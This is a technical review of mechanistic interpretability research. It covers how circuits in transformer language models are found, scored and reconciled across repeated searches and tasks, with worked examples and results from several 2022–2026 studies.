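# Reconciling Locally Discovered Circuits into a Consistent Account of a Whole Model

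## What a circuit is and what a whole-model account would require

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what a neural network does by analysing the computation inside it. Most of its results concern one behaviour at a time. A researcher picks something a language model does reliably, such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and looks for the small part of the network responsible. That part is called a circuit, meaning a sparse subgraph of the network's computational graph that accounts for a stated behaviour. The example above is an instance of indirect object identification (IOI), the best-studied case. Wang, Variengien and colleagues described a circuit of 26 attention heads for IOI in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022).

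Researchers have since found circuits for copying, comparing numbers, answering questions and many other tasks. Together, these circuits do not yet describe the whole model. They overlap, researchers found them using different prompts, and two circuits may come with different explanations of an attention head that appears in both. Nobody yet knows whether they can be merged into one causal account that holds for all inputs and under all interventions. That question is hard to state without first settling what researchers claim when they propose a circuit and how they check that claim.

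### The network as a graph

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. That vector starts the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues describe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) as a communication channel: a running sum that every later part of the network reads from and adds to. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, reading from the stream at one token and writing into it at another. MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons) transform what the stream holds at each position separately. If x is the stream entering an attention layer and h₁, h₂, … are the heads in that layer, the stream leaving it is

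x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + …

and the MLP block then adds its own output in the same way. At the end the network converts the sum into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token.

Because the stream is a sum, the output of each earlier component reaches each later component as a separate term, which justifies drawing the network as a directed graph. The nodes are the components (attention heads and MLP blocks), and an edge runs from each component to every later one that can read its output. Elhage and colleagues give each edge a "virtual weight", the product of the matrix through which the earlier component writes and the matrix through which the later one reads. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model that Wang and colleagues studied, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 components. With one node added for the input and one for the output, the graph has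 11,611 possible edges, of which a circuit keeps a small fraction.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Circuit Tracing* that whole components are too coarse to serve as nodes, because a single head or MLP block plays many unrelated roles across the text a model handles. Single neurons are often no better. The usual explanation is superposition: the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. The common remedy is to use features as nodes. A feature is a direction in activation space, usually found by a separate network (a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder) trained so that only a few features are active at once. Finer nodes should have more consistent roles, but this is not guaranteed. In *MIB* (2025), an interpretability benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, features from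 sparse autoencoders matched the variables of a task no better than raw neurons did.

### Patching, ablation and circuit faithfulness

The graph shows which components could influence others, but to find out which ones do, researchers intervene on a running model, most often by activation patching. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs. The model first processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations. It then processes "The Colosseum is in" and produces "Rome". In the third run, it processes the Colosseum prompt again while the researcher overwrites one activation with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. A full experiment repeats this across layers and positions.

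A patching result depends as much on the choice of the other prompt as on the choice of component. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that replacing the Colosseum with the Louvre locates where the model handles landmarks, while replacing the sentence with an Italian version locates where it stores the language. Patching does not detect components that the change does not affect. The result therefore describes the difference between two prompts and is not guaranteed to hold for prompts the researcher did not try.

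Ablation is a cruder related method that removes a component's contribution to see what the model can no longer do. The replacement can be zero, a mean over a reference set, or a value from another input. Zero is arbitrary, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it. They instead used means over similar sentences with three unrelated names, which remove information that varies across those sentences and keep information that stays constant.

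The choice of ablation method can change which edges belong in a circuit, even when the network stays the same. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders show this in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), using a tiny transformer compiled from a known program so that they knew the right answer in advance. The program computes the proportion of x's among the characters so far. One edge in it carries nothing useful except the positions of the tokens. Setting that edge to zero destroys the positions, so the edge belongs in the circuit. Replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing, because the positions are the same in every input, so under that test the edge does not belong.

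Patching can test whether an activation is necessary for a behaviour or sufficient to restore it. If a researcher inserts an activation from a corrupted prompt into a run on the clean prompt and the behaviour breaks, the activation was necessary. If the researcher inserts a clean activation into a corrupted run and the behaviour returns, the activation was sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a component C that depends on A and B. If C needs both, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back, so only the necessity test finds them. If either one is enough for C, restoring either one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one does not break it, so only the sufficiency test finds them.

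Real models contain either-or nodes. When Wang and colleagues knocked out every Name Mover Head, the heads that copy the right name to the output, the model's preference for that name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows how such nodes affect circuit discovery. The smallest set of edges that reproduces a behaviour includes every edge into each both-needed node but only one edge, no matter which, into each either-or node. The smallest set whose removal destroys the behaviour includes every edge into each either-or node but only one into each both-needed node. Two sound searches can therefore return different edges for the same mechanism.

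Circuit faithfulness measures how closely a circuit, run alone, reproduces the full model's behaviour. "Run alone" means that the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit. Mueller and colleagues define it as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where C is the circuit, N the full network, ∅ the network with every component ablated, and m a measure of performance, usually the gap between the logits of two competing answers. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the network, and 0 means that it does no better than the fully ablated one.

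On a similar measure, without the baseline, the IOI circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance. But when Miller and colleagues re-scored the same circuit with other defensible choices (edges instead of nodes, values from other inputs instead of means, all token positions instead of selected ones), the results ranged from below 0% to above 100%. Scores for individual prompts also varied widely around the average. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports that keeping all outgoing edges of each selected node, instead of only the edges the search had selected, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Circuit size also complicates comparison, so Mueller and colleagues score a search method by the area under its circuit-faithfulness curve over many circuit sizes, a measure also used by the competition in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP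 2025 Shared Task* (2025). Because a circuit-faithfulness score depends on the prompts and the ablation method as well as the circuit, two circuits' high scores may not be comparable.

### From a subgraph to a causal model

A circuit specifies nodes and edges but not what the nodes compute. Working that out is slower than finding the circuit. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), software increasingly finds the circuits, but explaining them still largely requires human analysis.

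Causal abstraction is a theory of when such an explanation is correct. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) starts with the causal model, which is a set of variables, each computed from others by a stated function. Intervening on a variable means replacing its function with a fixed value. A neural network is already a causal model, with its activations as variables, and in that sense researchers know every causal fact about it. But they lack a second model that makes the same predictions with few variables and understandable functions.

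An alignment connects the two. It assigns each high-level variable a set of neurons and a rule for translating their activations into a value of the variable, and it ignores the remaining neurons. Geiger and colleagues work through a network that takes two pairs of shapes as input and outputs True if the shapes are equal within both pairs or within neither. The obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, Y₁ (whether the first two shapes are equal) and Y₂ (whether the last two are equal), and outputs whether Y₁ and Y₂ agree. The alignment assigns Y₁ to four neurons in the first hidden layer and Y₂ to the other four.

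To test the alignment, the researcher performs an interchange intervention, which is activation patching carried out on both the algorithm and the network. For example, suppose the base input is triangle, triangle, triangle, square, so Y₁ is True, Y₂ is False, and the output is False. The source input is square, triangle, triangle, triangle, so Y₁ is False. The intervention keeps the base input but gives Y₁ its value from the source. In the algorithm, Y₁ and Y₂ now agree because both are False, so the output becomes True. If the alignment is right, copying the source activations of the four Y₁ neurons into the network's run on the base input must also change the network's answer to True.

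Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests in which the two models give the same output. In a lightly simplified form of the formula that Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger use in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), for a high-level variable X and a set D of pairs of base input b and source input s,

IIA = (1/|D|) · Σ 1[ N(b, with X's neurons set from s) = H(b, with X set from s) ]

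where N is the network, H the high-level model, the sum runs over all pairs in D, and 1[…] equals 1 when the equation inside holds and 0 otherwise. At 100%, in the reading of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the high-level model exactly abstracts the network, and lower values say how good an approximation it is. Exactness here reaches only as far as the interventions that went into D. IIA is still in use as a graded score, as Asiaee notes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026). It has a loophole that Pîslar and colleagues point out: a high-level model with no intermediate variables fits any network trivially, and it explains nothing.

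### Three kinds of "local" and four tests

Researchers use "local" loosely, for results that cover one prompt, one task or one feature. The attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues are local to one prompt. Each maps the features active on a single piece of text, and it may show a path that the model does not use on the next prompt. The IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues tested on sentences from 15 templates, is local to one task. A task circuit averages over differences between prompts and so may hide them. A circuit is local to one feature when the researcher takes that feature as the target and asks which earlier nodes drive it. Such a circuit can hold across many prompts without reaching the model's output.

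A whole-model account has to do more than any of these. Four tests are reasonable: it should cover all inputs, state a role for every node, make correct predictions when several circuits change at once, and be smaller than the network.

A circuit, by construction, covers only the behaviour it was defined for. In Geiger and colleagues' formal version of a circuit claim, once the rest of the network is ablated, the output is undefined for any input outside that behaviour. Even a small change to a prompt can take it outside what a circuit analysis covers. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary a second time ("Mary had a good day"), GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name on 23% of prompts, compared with 0.7% of the original ones. Some heads in the circuit attended to the extra "Mary", a pattern that Wang and colleagues' analysis did not cover.

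The IOI circuit includes induction heads, which earlier work had described as continuing a repeated pattern by promoting "B" after "A B … A". In the IOI circuit, the same kind of head signals the position of a repeated name. Both descriptions of the head's role can be right, and an account may keep both if it states which inputs each applies to. Pîslar and colleagues build causal models of this sort, in which the input determines which intermediate variables are used.

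Matching a model under joint interventions is harder than it looks, even for a single circuit. Wang and colleagues removed the same set of heads from a circuit and from the full model, then compared their performance. The gap was small when the set was random or contained only one class of head, but sets they deliberately searched for produced gaps as large as 87% of the model's original performance. If a circuit can match the intact model and still diverge this far when heads are removed, checking circuits separately gives little assurance about what happens when a researcher intervenes on two of them together.

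The size test is needed because the network itself trivially passes the other tests. There is no agreed threshold for how much smaller than the network an account must be, so a description half the size of GPT-2 small would technically pass without being useful.

### Two circuits that share a head

The following invented network uses numbers small enough to check by hand. Early heads P and Q write the numbers p and q into the residual stream. A third early head, S, writes s, which is 1 if the prompt is a list and 0 if it is a story. A later head H reads all three and writes h = s·p + q. The output is y = p + h.

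One researcher studies lists and another studies stories. Each takes a clean prompt with p = 3 and q = 2 and a corrupted prompt of the same kind with p = q = 0, then patches the corrupted value into one edge at a time.

| Edge patched | Output on lists | Output on stories |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8 | 5 |
| P → output | 5 | 2 |
| H → output | 3 | 3 |
| Q → H | 6 | 3 |
| P → H | 5 | 5 (no change) |
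| S → H | 8 (no change) | 5 (no change) |

The list circuit has four edges and the story circuit has three. Both contain P and H, but only the list circuit has an edge between them. This is a merge conflict, a disagreement between two local results about something both cover.

Taking the intersection drops P → H. Run alone on lists, the intersection outputs 5 where the network outputs 8, a circuit faithfulness of 0.63. The union reproduces both the 8 and the 5, but it shows P acting through H on every prompt, which is false for stories, and it lacks S → H, the edge that determines when P → H has any effect. Neither researcher could have found that edge, because s never varied within either set of prompts, just as the positions never varied in the compiled transformer of Miller and colleagues. Replacing s with its mean over lists and stories together, 0.5, makes the union output 6.5 on both.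 No rule for combining the two circuits can recover S → H, because neither circuit contains it. Finding it requires a new experiment that patches between a list and a story.

If H instead writes +q on lists and −q on stories, the clean outputs become 5 and 1, and both searches return the same three edges: P → output, Q → H and H → output. The graphs' union and intersection are therefore identical, but the explanations conflict. The first researcher reports that H adds Q's number to the output, and the second that H subtracts it. An account that keeps both labels can't determine whether the output on a given prompt is 5 or 1. An account that keeps only what the labels have in common (H passes on the size of Q's number) loses the sign. Picking one label also fails, because when interchange interventions swap non-zero values of q between prompts, "H adds" scores an IIA of 100% on lists, 0% on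 stories and 50% on an even mixture. The rule h = (2s − 1)·q works for both prompt types, but it again requires S.

Statisticians have long worked on reconciling edges. Some of their methods learn a large causal graph by running a small search around each variable, then resolve cases where one search finds an edge and another does not. The AND rule keeps an edge only if both searches find it, like intersection, while the OR rule keeps it if either does, like union. Other methods combine results from studies that measured different variables, a situation similar to that of two researchers who never varied s. These methods don't resolve the conflict over roles, because a causal graph shows that H depends on Q but not whether H adds or subtracts, which requires a causal model that specifies its functions.

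## Repeated circuit searches on the same task

Repeated circuit searches on the same model and task usually return different edges. Most search methods return a single subgraph, though, and researchers often write about "the IOI circuit" or "the induction circuit" as if each task had exactly one. Before merging circuits across tasks, researchers need to determine whether the differing edges reflect different mechanisms or only different descriptions of the same one.

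### How much repeated searches differ

Some of the variation comes from choices that should not matter. ACDC, a widely used search algorithm, starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output, deleting each edge whose ablation barely changes the model's predictions. The order in which it visits the heads within a layer is arbitrary. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, shuffled that order for IOI in GPT-2 and kept everything else fixed. The resulting circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in every circuit, and 608 appeared in at least one. They also tried edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge without patching them one by one. EAP is deterministic, but changing the names in the prompts, for example from John and Mary to Alice and Bob, changed which edges it selected.

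Chen and colleagues then deliberately searched for different circuits for the same task. They used gradient descent to learn which edges to keep, and after finding one circuit, they penalized reusing its edges. On IOI this produced circuit A with 1,158 edges and circuit B with 1,289, each under 4% of the graph. Run alone, with every other edge set to zero, both scored the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared 96 edges, compared with about 46 expected for two random sets of the same sizes. Even without the penalty, the circuits from 20 searches with different random starting points had only 20 edges in common, although they averaged 987 edges and 99.95% accuracy. Results were similar on eight other benchmark tasks.

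Chen and colleagues explain this by assuming that the network is roughly linear near a given input, so its preference for an answer is a sum of contributions from edges. There are so many possible subsets of edges that some with few edges in common must have almost the same sum. When the right answer leads by a clear margin, a small difference in the sum does not change the prediction. They prove that low-overlap circuits exist under these assumptions, and conclude that several mechanisms for one task are active at the same time in normal operation.

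That conclusion goes further than the IOI result supports. Deleting circuit A from the full network reduced accuracy to 46%, about the same as guessing between two names, even though 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges were still in place. B therefore does not act as a backup for A. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or B succeeds alone only because nothing else is running to interfere with it. In both cases, finding two sufficient subsets is weak evidence that the intact network computes the answer twice.

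How much circuits disagree also depends on how much of the model's behaviour they have to reproduce. Chen and colleagues used Edge Pruning, another gradient-based search method, and first required circuits only to pick the right name. Of the 644 edges that appeared in any circuit, 35 appeared in all of them. When they required circuits to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, 226 of 787 edges appeared in all of them. A whole-model account has to meet the stricter requirement, so the near-zero overlaps probably overstate the problem for such an account.

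### Phantom specialization

Low overlap matters less for merging if the circuits perform the same function. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on a literal copying task by changing only how common the input words were. Each prompt contains five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and the model must produce the target. The words have no meaningful connection, so the rule is the same for rare and common ones.

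The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data of Pythia, a family of open language models, and matched the bands for word length. A fifth condition, the control, drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC three times per condition on each of five Pythia models, which ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and drew new words each time. This produced 75 circuits and took about 736 GPU-hours.

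At first the circuits looked specialised by word frequency. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, and the confidence interval for the gap excluded zero. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 between them, measured by the Jaccard index (the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in either). In the four larger models, circuits for the rarest words were also larger than circuits for the most common words. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored 72% on rarer words.

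To test whether the structural differences had any effect, the researchers sorted edges by how many of the five conditions had selected them. They call the edges selected in all five the universal core, and those selected in only one band-specific. They started with the universal core, added one band's specific edges, and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others. Transfer efficiency is the average gain on the other bands divided by the gain on the edges' own band. It is close to 0 if the edges help only their own band and 1 if they help every band equally.

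In the largest model, band-specific edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. The same number of random edges raised accuracy by 0.010. Transfer efficiency was lowest in the 70-million-parameter model, at 81%. Between 87% and 93% of band-specific edges appeared in only one of the three searches on their own band, so most were not a stable property of that band. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, meaning that circuits differ in structure without a matching difference in what they compute.

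Interchange interventions supported the same conclusion. The researchers copied the residual stream at the final position from a source prompt into another prompt and checked whether the model then gave the source prompt's answer. Models above 70 million parameters did so at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

By itself, the universal core recovered 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. However, edges selected in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The researchers attribute the core's shortfall to interchangeable edges, like those into the either-or nodes described earlier, where tiny differences between inputs decide which edge a search keeps. Requiring an edge to appear in every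 circuit then discards edges that most of the circuits rely on.

Most earlier studies would have missed this because they used source-level evaluation, which keeps all outgoing edges of each selected component, instead of edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the selected edges. The 85-point inflation mentioned earlier comes from the largest model's universal core, the intersection of its five circuits, which scored about 12% at edge level and 97% at source level. A researcher using source-level evaluation would have concluded that this core was a nearly complete account of the task.

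A finding of no difference is informative only if the tests can detect a difference when one exists. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case in which they knew there were two mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, ablating attention heads damaged only copying, and ablating MLP blocks damaged only the memorised answers. In these six models, circuits for different rules had an average overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on one rule, and transfer efficiency was −0.06. The tests can therefore detect specialization when one mechanism lies mainly in attention heads and the other mainly in MLP blocks, but two mechanisms in a pretrained model could be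 much less cleanly separated.

Each band's own edges still had a small accuracy advantage of 0.016 to 0.029, which was statistically significant in all five models. The researchers attribute it to their ablation method, which replaces values with those from another input, because the advantage nearly vanished when they used zeros instead. But with zeros, adding the edges hardly improved accuracy in the three largest models, so there was little improvement to compare. When they used means, the advantage was not significant, but the estimates for those three models were larger than with the original method (0.048 to 0.069). Some weak specialization by word frequency is still possible.

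The researchers repeated the main tests on subject-verb agreement, where the model chooses "is" or "are" to match the subject when a nearer noun has the opposite number. Transfer efficiency was between 94% and 99%, and edges selected in at least three of five conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. Rare-word circuits were not consistently larger this time, so that pattern seems specific to the copying task.

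All these results come from one model family and two simple tasks. The smallest advantage the copying experiment could reliably detect was between 0.013 and 0.026, depending on the model. ACDC kept or removed each edge for all text positions at once, so the transfer test could not show whether two bands used the same edge at different positions. The experiment also did not examine features inside components, where a study of different prompts found its clearest differences.

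### Prompt families

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for every IOI prompt. Their method, ACC++, explains why an attention head attends from one token to another. The strength of that attention depends on the product

x_dᵀ Ω x_s

where x_d and x_s are the residual streams at the two tokens and Ω is a matrix of the head's weights. A singular value decomposition splits Ω into pairs of directions, each of which acts as a separate channel. What one earlier component writes along one of these directions is a candidate signal. ACC++ removes the most influential signals until the attention falls below a threshold, records those signals as edges, and repeats the process for the attention heads that sent them. It needs only one run of the model and no patching.

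The prompts came in two name orders. In ABBA prompts, the name that is the correct answer comes first ("While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to"). In BABA prompts, it comes second ("Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to"). Each order appeared in 15 wordings. Franco and colleagues grouped the circuits by how many edges they shared, counting edges as shared only if they also used the same direction. GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly into an ABBA family and a BABA family. Pythia-160M's circuits formed more families, which were smaller and corresponded to the prompts' wording.

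Both GPT-2 families use head 9 in layer 9, which copies the right name to the output, but the head receives different signals in each. Franco and colleagues compared the families by taking the most typical circuit from each and combining the signals arriving at each head. For this head, the combined signals at the attending token pointed in partly opposite directions (their cosine similarity was negative). On the BABA prompt, four earlier heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a parallel pair, and the copying head responded to that mark. On the ABBA prompt, where the answer is the first name, it responded to more general cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and the researchers call them suggestive.

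This does not contradict Bayat Makou and colleagues, because the two studies changed different things. Replacing common words with rare ones does not change how the model could find the answer, but reversing the names does, because answering with the second name is correct on BABA prompts and wrong on ABBA prompts. Both studies included Pythia-160M, which could use one mechanism for rare and common words and still respond differently to different wordings.

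They also counted different things. GPT-2 small has 10,296 possible edges of the kind ACC++ traces, but 658,944 combinations of an edge and a direction. The model can send different signals along the same edge for two prompts, as it does at the copying head, and only a comparison of signals reveals that difference.

The studies conflict on what structural differences prove. Franco and colleagues did not run a circuit from one family on prompts from another, and phantom specialization is a reason not to infer separate mechanisms without that test. The conflicting signals at the copying head make the case for separate mechanisms stronger than low overlap alone would, but they don't prove it.

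One experiment by Chen and colleagues comes close to the missing test. They intersected many IOI circuits, searched what remained, and found a three-edge path that picks the right name 86.7% of the time by itself. When they prohibited these edges, their search found no circuit with accuracy above 80% on the mixed task. Separate searches for ABBA and BABA circuits found good ones for both without using the path. The three edges are therefore hard to avoid only if one circuit has to handle both name orders. This supports treating the orders separately, although it does not show how an ABBA circuit would perform on BABA prompts. It also means the number of circuits a task needs depends partly on how the researcher defines the task.

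### Rules for combining searches

When a researcher has several circuits for the same task, the usual way to combine them is to count how often each edge appears. If n searches return the edge sets E₁, …, Eₙ, the stability of an edge e is

s(e) = (1/n) · Σ 1[ e is in Eᵢ ]

and the combined circuit contains every edge with s(e) ≥ τ, for some threshold τ between 0 and 1. Setting τ to 1 gives the intersection, setting it to 1/n gives the union, and requiring more than half gives a majority vote. Any result of this kind is a consensus circuit, and its meaning depends on the threshold and on what varied between the searches.

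The intersection and the union both become worse descriptions as researchers run more searches. Suppose the searches are independent and each has a 90% chance of finding a particular edge. After 20 searches, that edge has only a 12% chance of being in the intersection. An edge that turns up by accident in 5% of searches has a 64% chance of being in the union. A majority vote would almost certainly classify both edges correctly. Both problems appeared in the 20 IOI searches by Chen and colleagues, where the intersection had 20 edges and the union had 6,560, more than six times as many as an average circuit.

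A small intersection can still score well if the task is scored leniently. An intersection of 11 edges in the same IOI experiments got over 90% of prompts right, while the universal core for copying in the largest Pythia model got about 12%. An IOI answer counts as correct if the model ranks the right name above the wrong one, so guessing gives 50%, whereas a copying answer counts only if the model ranks the exact word above every other word in its vocabulary.

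Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping edges that appear in at least two, with five or more searches for models above a billion parameters. But majority voting can remove every edge into an either-or node. Suppose such a node has three incoming edges, and each search keeps one of them at random. Each edge appears in about a third of the circuits, so the vote removes all three, although every circuit contained one. The union keeps all three but doesn't show that one is enough. To describe the node correctly, we need to know that the three edges never appear together. Stability scores discard this information because they count each edge separately.

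That happened too rarely to matter in the copying experiment, since the edges found in at least three of five conditions recovered almost everything. It may happen more on tasks with more redundancy. Exhaustive searches of small networks, which Bayat Makou and colleagues cite, found many error-free circuits for the same function.

### Consensus across pruning thresholds

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) applies the same counting rule to attribution graphs. The full graph for one prompt is too large to read, so researchers prune it to the nodes and edges that carry a chosen share of the total influence on the output. The choice of share is arbitrary, and changing it changes the circuit. *CIRCUS* prunes one graph with several pairs of node and edge thresholds and keeps only the edges that survive every time, which it calls core. It calls other edges contingent if they survive at least half the time,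 and treats the rest as noise.

If both thresholds get stricter from one pruning to the next, the consensus is identical to the strictest pruning and the others add nothing. Parekh avoided this by tightening one threshold while loosening the other, so that one pruning might keep few nodes but many edges and another the opposite. With nine such prunings, the consensus matched one of them exactly on only 8 of 50 prompts in Gemma-2-2B and on none of 20 in Llama-3.2-1B.

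The main result is that consensus circuits are about 40 times smaller than the union and retain comparable influence. The edge counts that match this ratio (625 core edges, or 2.5% of the union) come from a run with three prunings, each stricter than the last. The consensus in that run was the same as the strictest pruning, so the ratio is weak evidence about the benefit of combining different prunings.

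"Influence retained" is the sum of the absolute weights of the edges in the circuit, divided by the same sum for the full graph. With nine prunings it averaged 0.81 in Gemma and 0.89 in Llama. Parekh describes it as a structural proxy and not a causal measure, because it is calculated without changing anything in the model. Two edges with weights of +5 and −5 into the same node add 10 to the total even if their effects cancel. A circuit could retain 80% of the influence and still fail to produce the right answer when run alone. The measure also doesn't separate good circuits from bad ones very well. On 13 of the 50 Gemma prompts, the consensus scored no higher than a random selection of the same number of edges from the union.

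Parekh also ran a causal test. On 20 prompts, he patched the consensus circuit's nodes with activations from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the output moved towards that answer. The average shift was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for randomly chosen nodes and 34.2 for every node in the union. The consensus nodes clearly matter, but patching them produced only 57% of the shift from patching the whole union. Patching a node changes everything it sends out, so this test, like source-level evaluation, cannot confirm the particular edges that CIRCUS selected.

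Like the attribution graph it comes from, a CIRCUS consensus also describes only one prompt.

### Bootstrapped and ensembled circuits

Researchers can also combine the scores that determine which edges go in a circuit, rather than voting on finished circuits. Two teams tried this in the 2025 BlackboxNLP shared task, which evaluates methods using the circuit-faithfulness curve described earlier. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. Circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so 0 is best. A CPR well above 1 means that the circuits give the right answer a larger margin than the full model does. A high CPR is useful for finding components that help with a task, but a description of the model should match the model's behavior, which CMD measures.

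Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, started from EAP-IG, a more accurate version of EAP that averages gradients along a path between two inputs. It gives an edge a positive score if the edge helps with the task and a negative score if it hurts. They bootstrapped these scores by resampling the training prompts ten times and scoring every edge each time. In GPT-2 on IOI, 9.1% of edges with non-negligible scores were positive in some samples and negative in others. Their bootstrap filter keeps an edge only if the confidence interval for its average score lies entirely on one side of a cut-off.

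They also changed the method for selecting a circuit's edges. The standard method works backwards from the output, adding the best-scoring edges as it goes. They instead used integer linear programming to find the connected set of at most k edges with the highest total score. For CMD, they also required a minimum share of the edges to have positive scores.

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined different scoring methods. Their parallel ensemble averages each edge's scores from EAP and two versions of EAP-IG. The mean gave better results than the maximum, which works like a union, or the minimum, which works like an intersection. Their sequential ensemble starts Edge Pruning, a slower and more precise method, from EAP-IG scores. A hybrid averages all four sets of scores.

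*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* gives these scores on hidden test data, with CMD before the slash and CPR after it:

| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG alone | 0.03 / 1.85 | 0.02 / 1.63 | 0.08 / 1.16 |
| Parallel ensemble | 0.02 / 2.11 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.07 / 0.79 |
| Sequential ensemble | 0.03 / 2.37 | 0.02 / 1.71 | 0.07 / 1.16 |
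| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 / 2.43 | 0.02 / 1.88 | 0.04 / 1.19 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.02 / 1.89 | 0.01 / 1.71 | 0.08 / 1.04 |

Most of the improvement is in CPR. EAP-IG alone already had a CMD close to 0 on IOI, and the only sizeable CMD gain is the hybrid's on multiple-choice questions. Mondorf and colleagues report slightly better hidden-test scores for EAP-IG alone, and with those scores the hybrid would only match it on average CMD. On multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1, the approach of Nikankin and colleagues did much worse than EAP-IG alone, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.14.

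Nikankin and colleagues' tests of individual techniques are more informative than their final scores. Integer programming found sets of edges with much higher total scores than the standard method did, but circuit faithfulness hardly improved. This suggests that the edge scores are the weak point and that better edge selection cannot make up for it. Used alone, bootstrapping removed unstable edges and raised CPR on all six combinations of model and task, meaning the circuits did the task better. On IOI, however, it worsened CMD in GPT-2 (from 0.041 to 0.097) and Qwen-2.5 (from 0.025 to 0.285), meaning those circuits resembled the model less.

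An edge's score may change sign between samples because the edge helps on one family of prompts and hurts on another. The filter treats such an edge as noise. In the invented network from the previous section, when H adds Q's number on lists and subtracts it on stories, the edge from Q to H scores +2 on lists and −2 on stories. Over an even mixture, its average is close to zero and changes sign from one sample to the next, so the filter would delete an edge that matters on every prompt. Scoring ABBA and BABA prompts separately would show how many of the unstable IOI edges help on one and hurt on the other.

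## Comparing circuits found for different tasks

A whole-model account can be much smaller than a collection of circuits only if different tasks use the same parts of the network. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found early evidence of sharing between IOI and a task that looks unlike it. Later work found that unrelated tasks can also share most of their components, which makes it harder to say what sharing means.

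### Shared heads in GPT-2

In the second task, Colored Objects, a prompt lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. Merullo and colleagues studied both tasks in GPT-2 Medium with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one chosen component sends to another.

In the IOI circuit, early heads detect the repeated name, inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from it, and the mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. A "negative mover head" lowers the repeated name's score. In the Colored Objects circuit, early heads detect the repeated object, content gatherer heads carry information about it to the end of the prompt, and mover heads copy a colour. The two circuits contain 32 distinct heads and share 25 of them (78%). The other seven are the three inhibition heads and the negative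 mover head in the IOI circuit, and the three content gatherer heads in the Colored Objects circuit.

This overlap shows that the same heads matter for both tasks, but not that they interact in the same way. Merullo and colleagues tested the interaction by trying to correct GPT-2 Medium's errors on the colour task. The model always answered with one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active on these prompts, but they spread their attention over all three colours, which did not help the mover heads select the right one. When the researchers forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% and the model made no new mistakes.

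Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%. The mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours and contributed about three times as much to the right answer. These are the effects expected from the IOI circuit, so its connection from inhibition heads to mover heads also works on very different prompts. However, the researchers had to supply the information about which colours were wrong, so the result doesn't show that the model normally benefits from this connection on Colored Objects.

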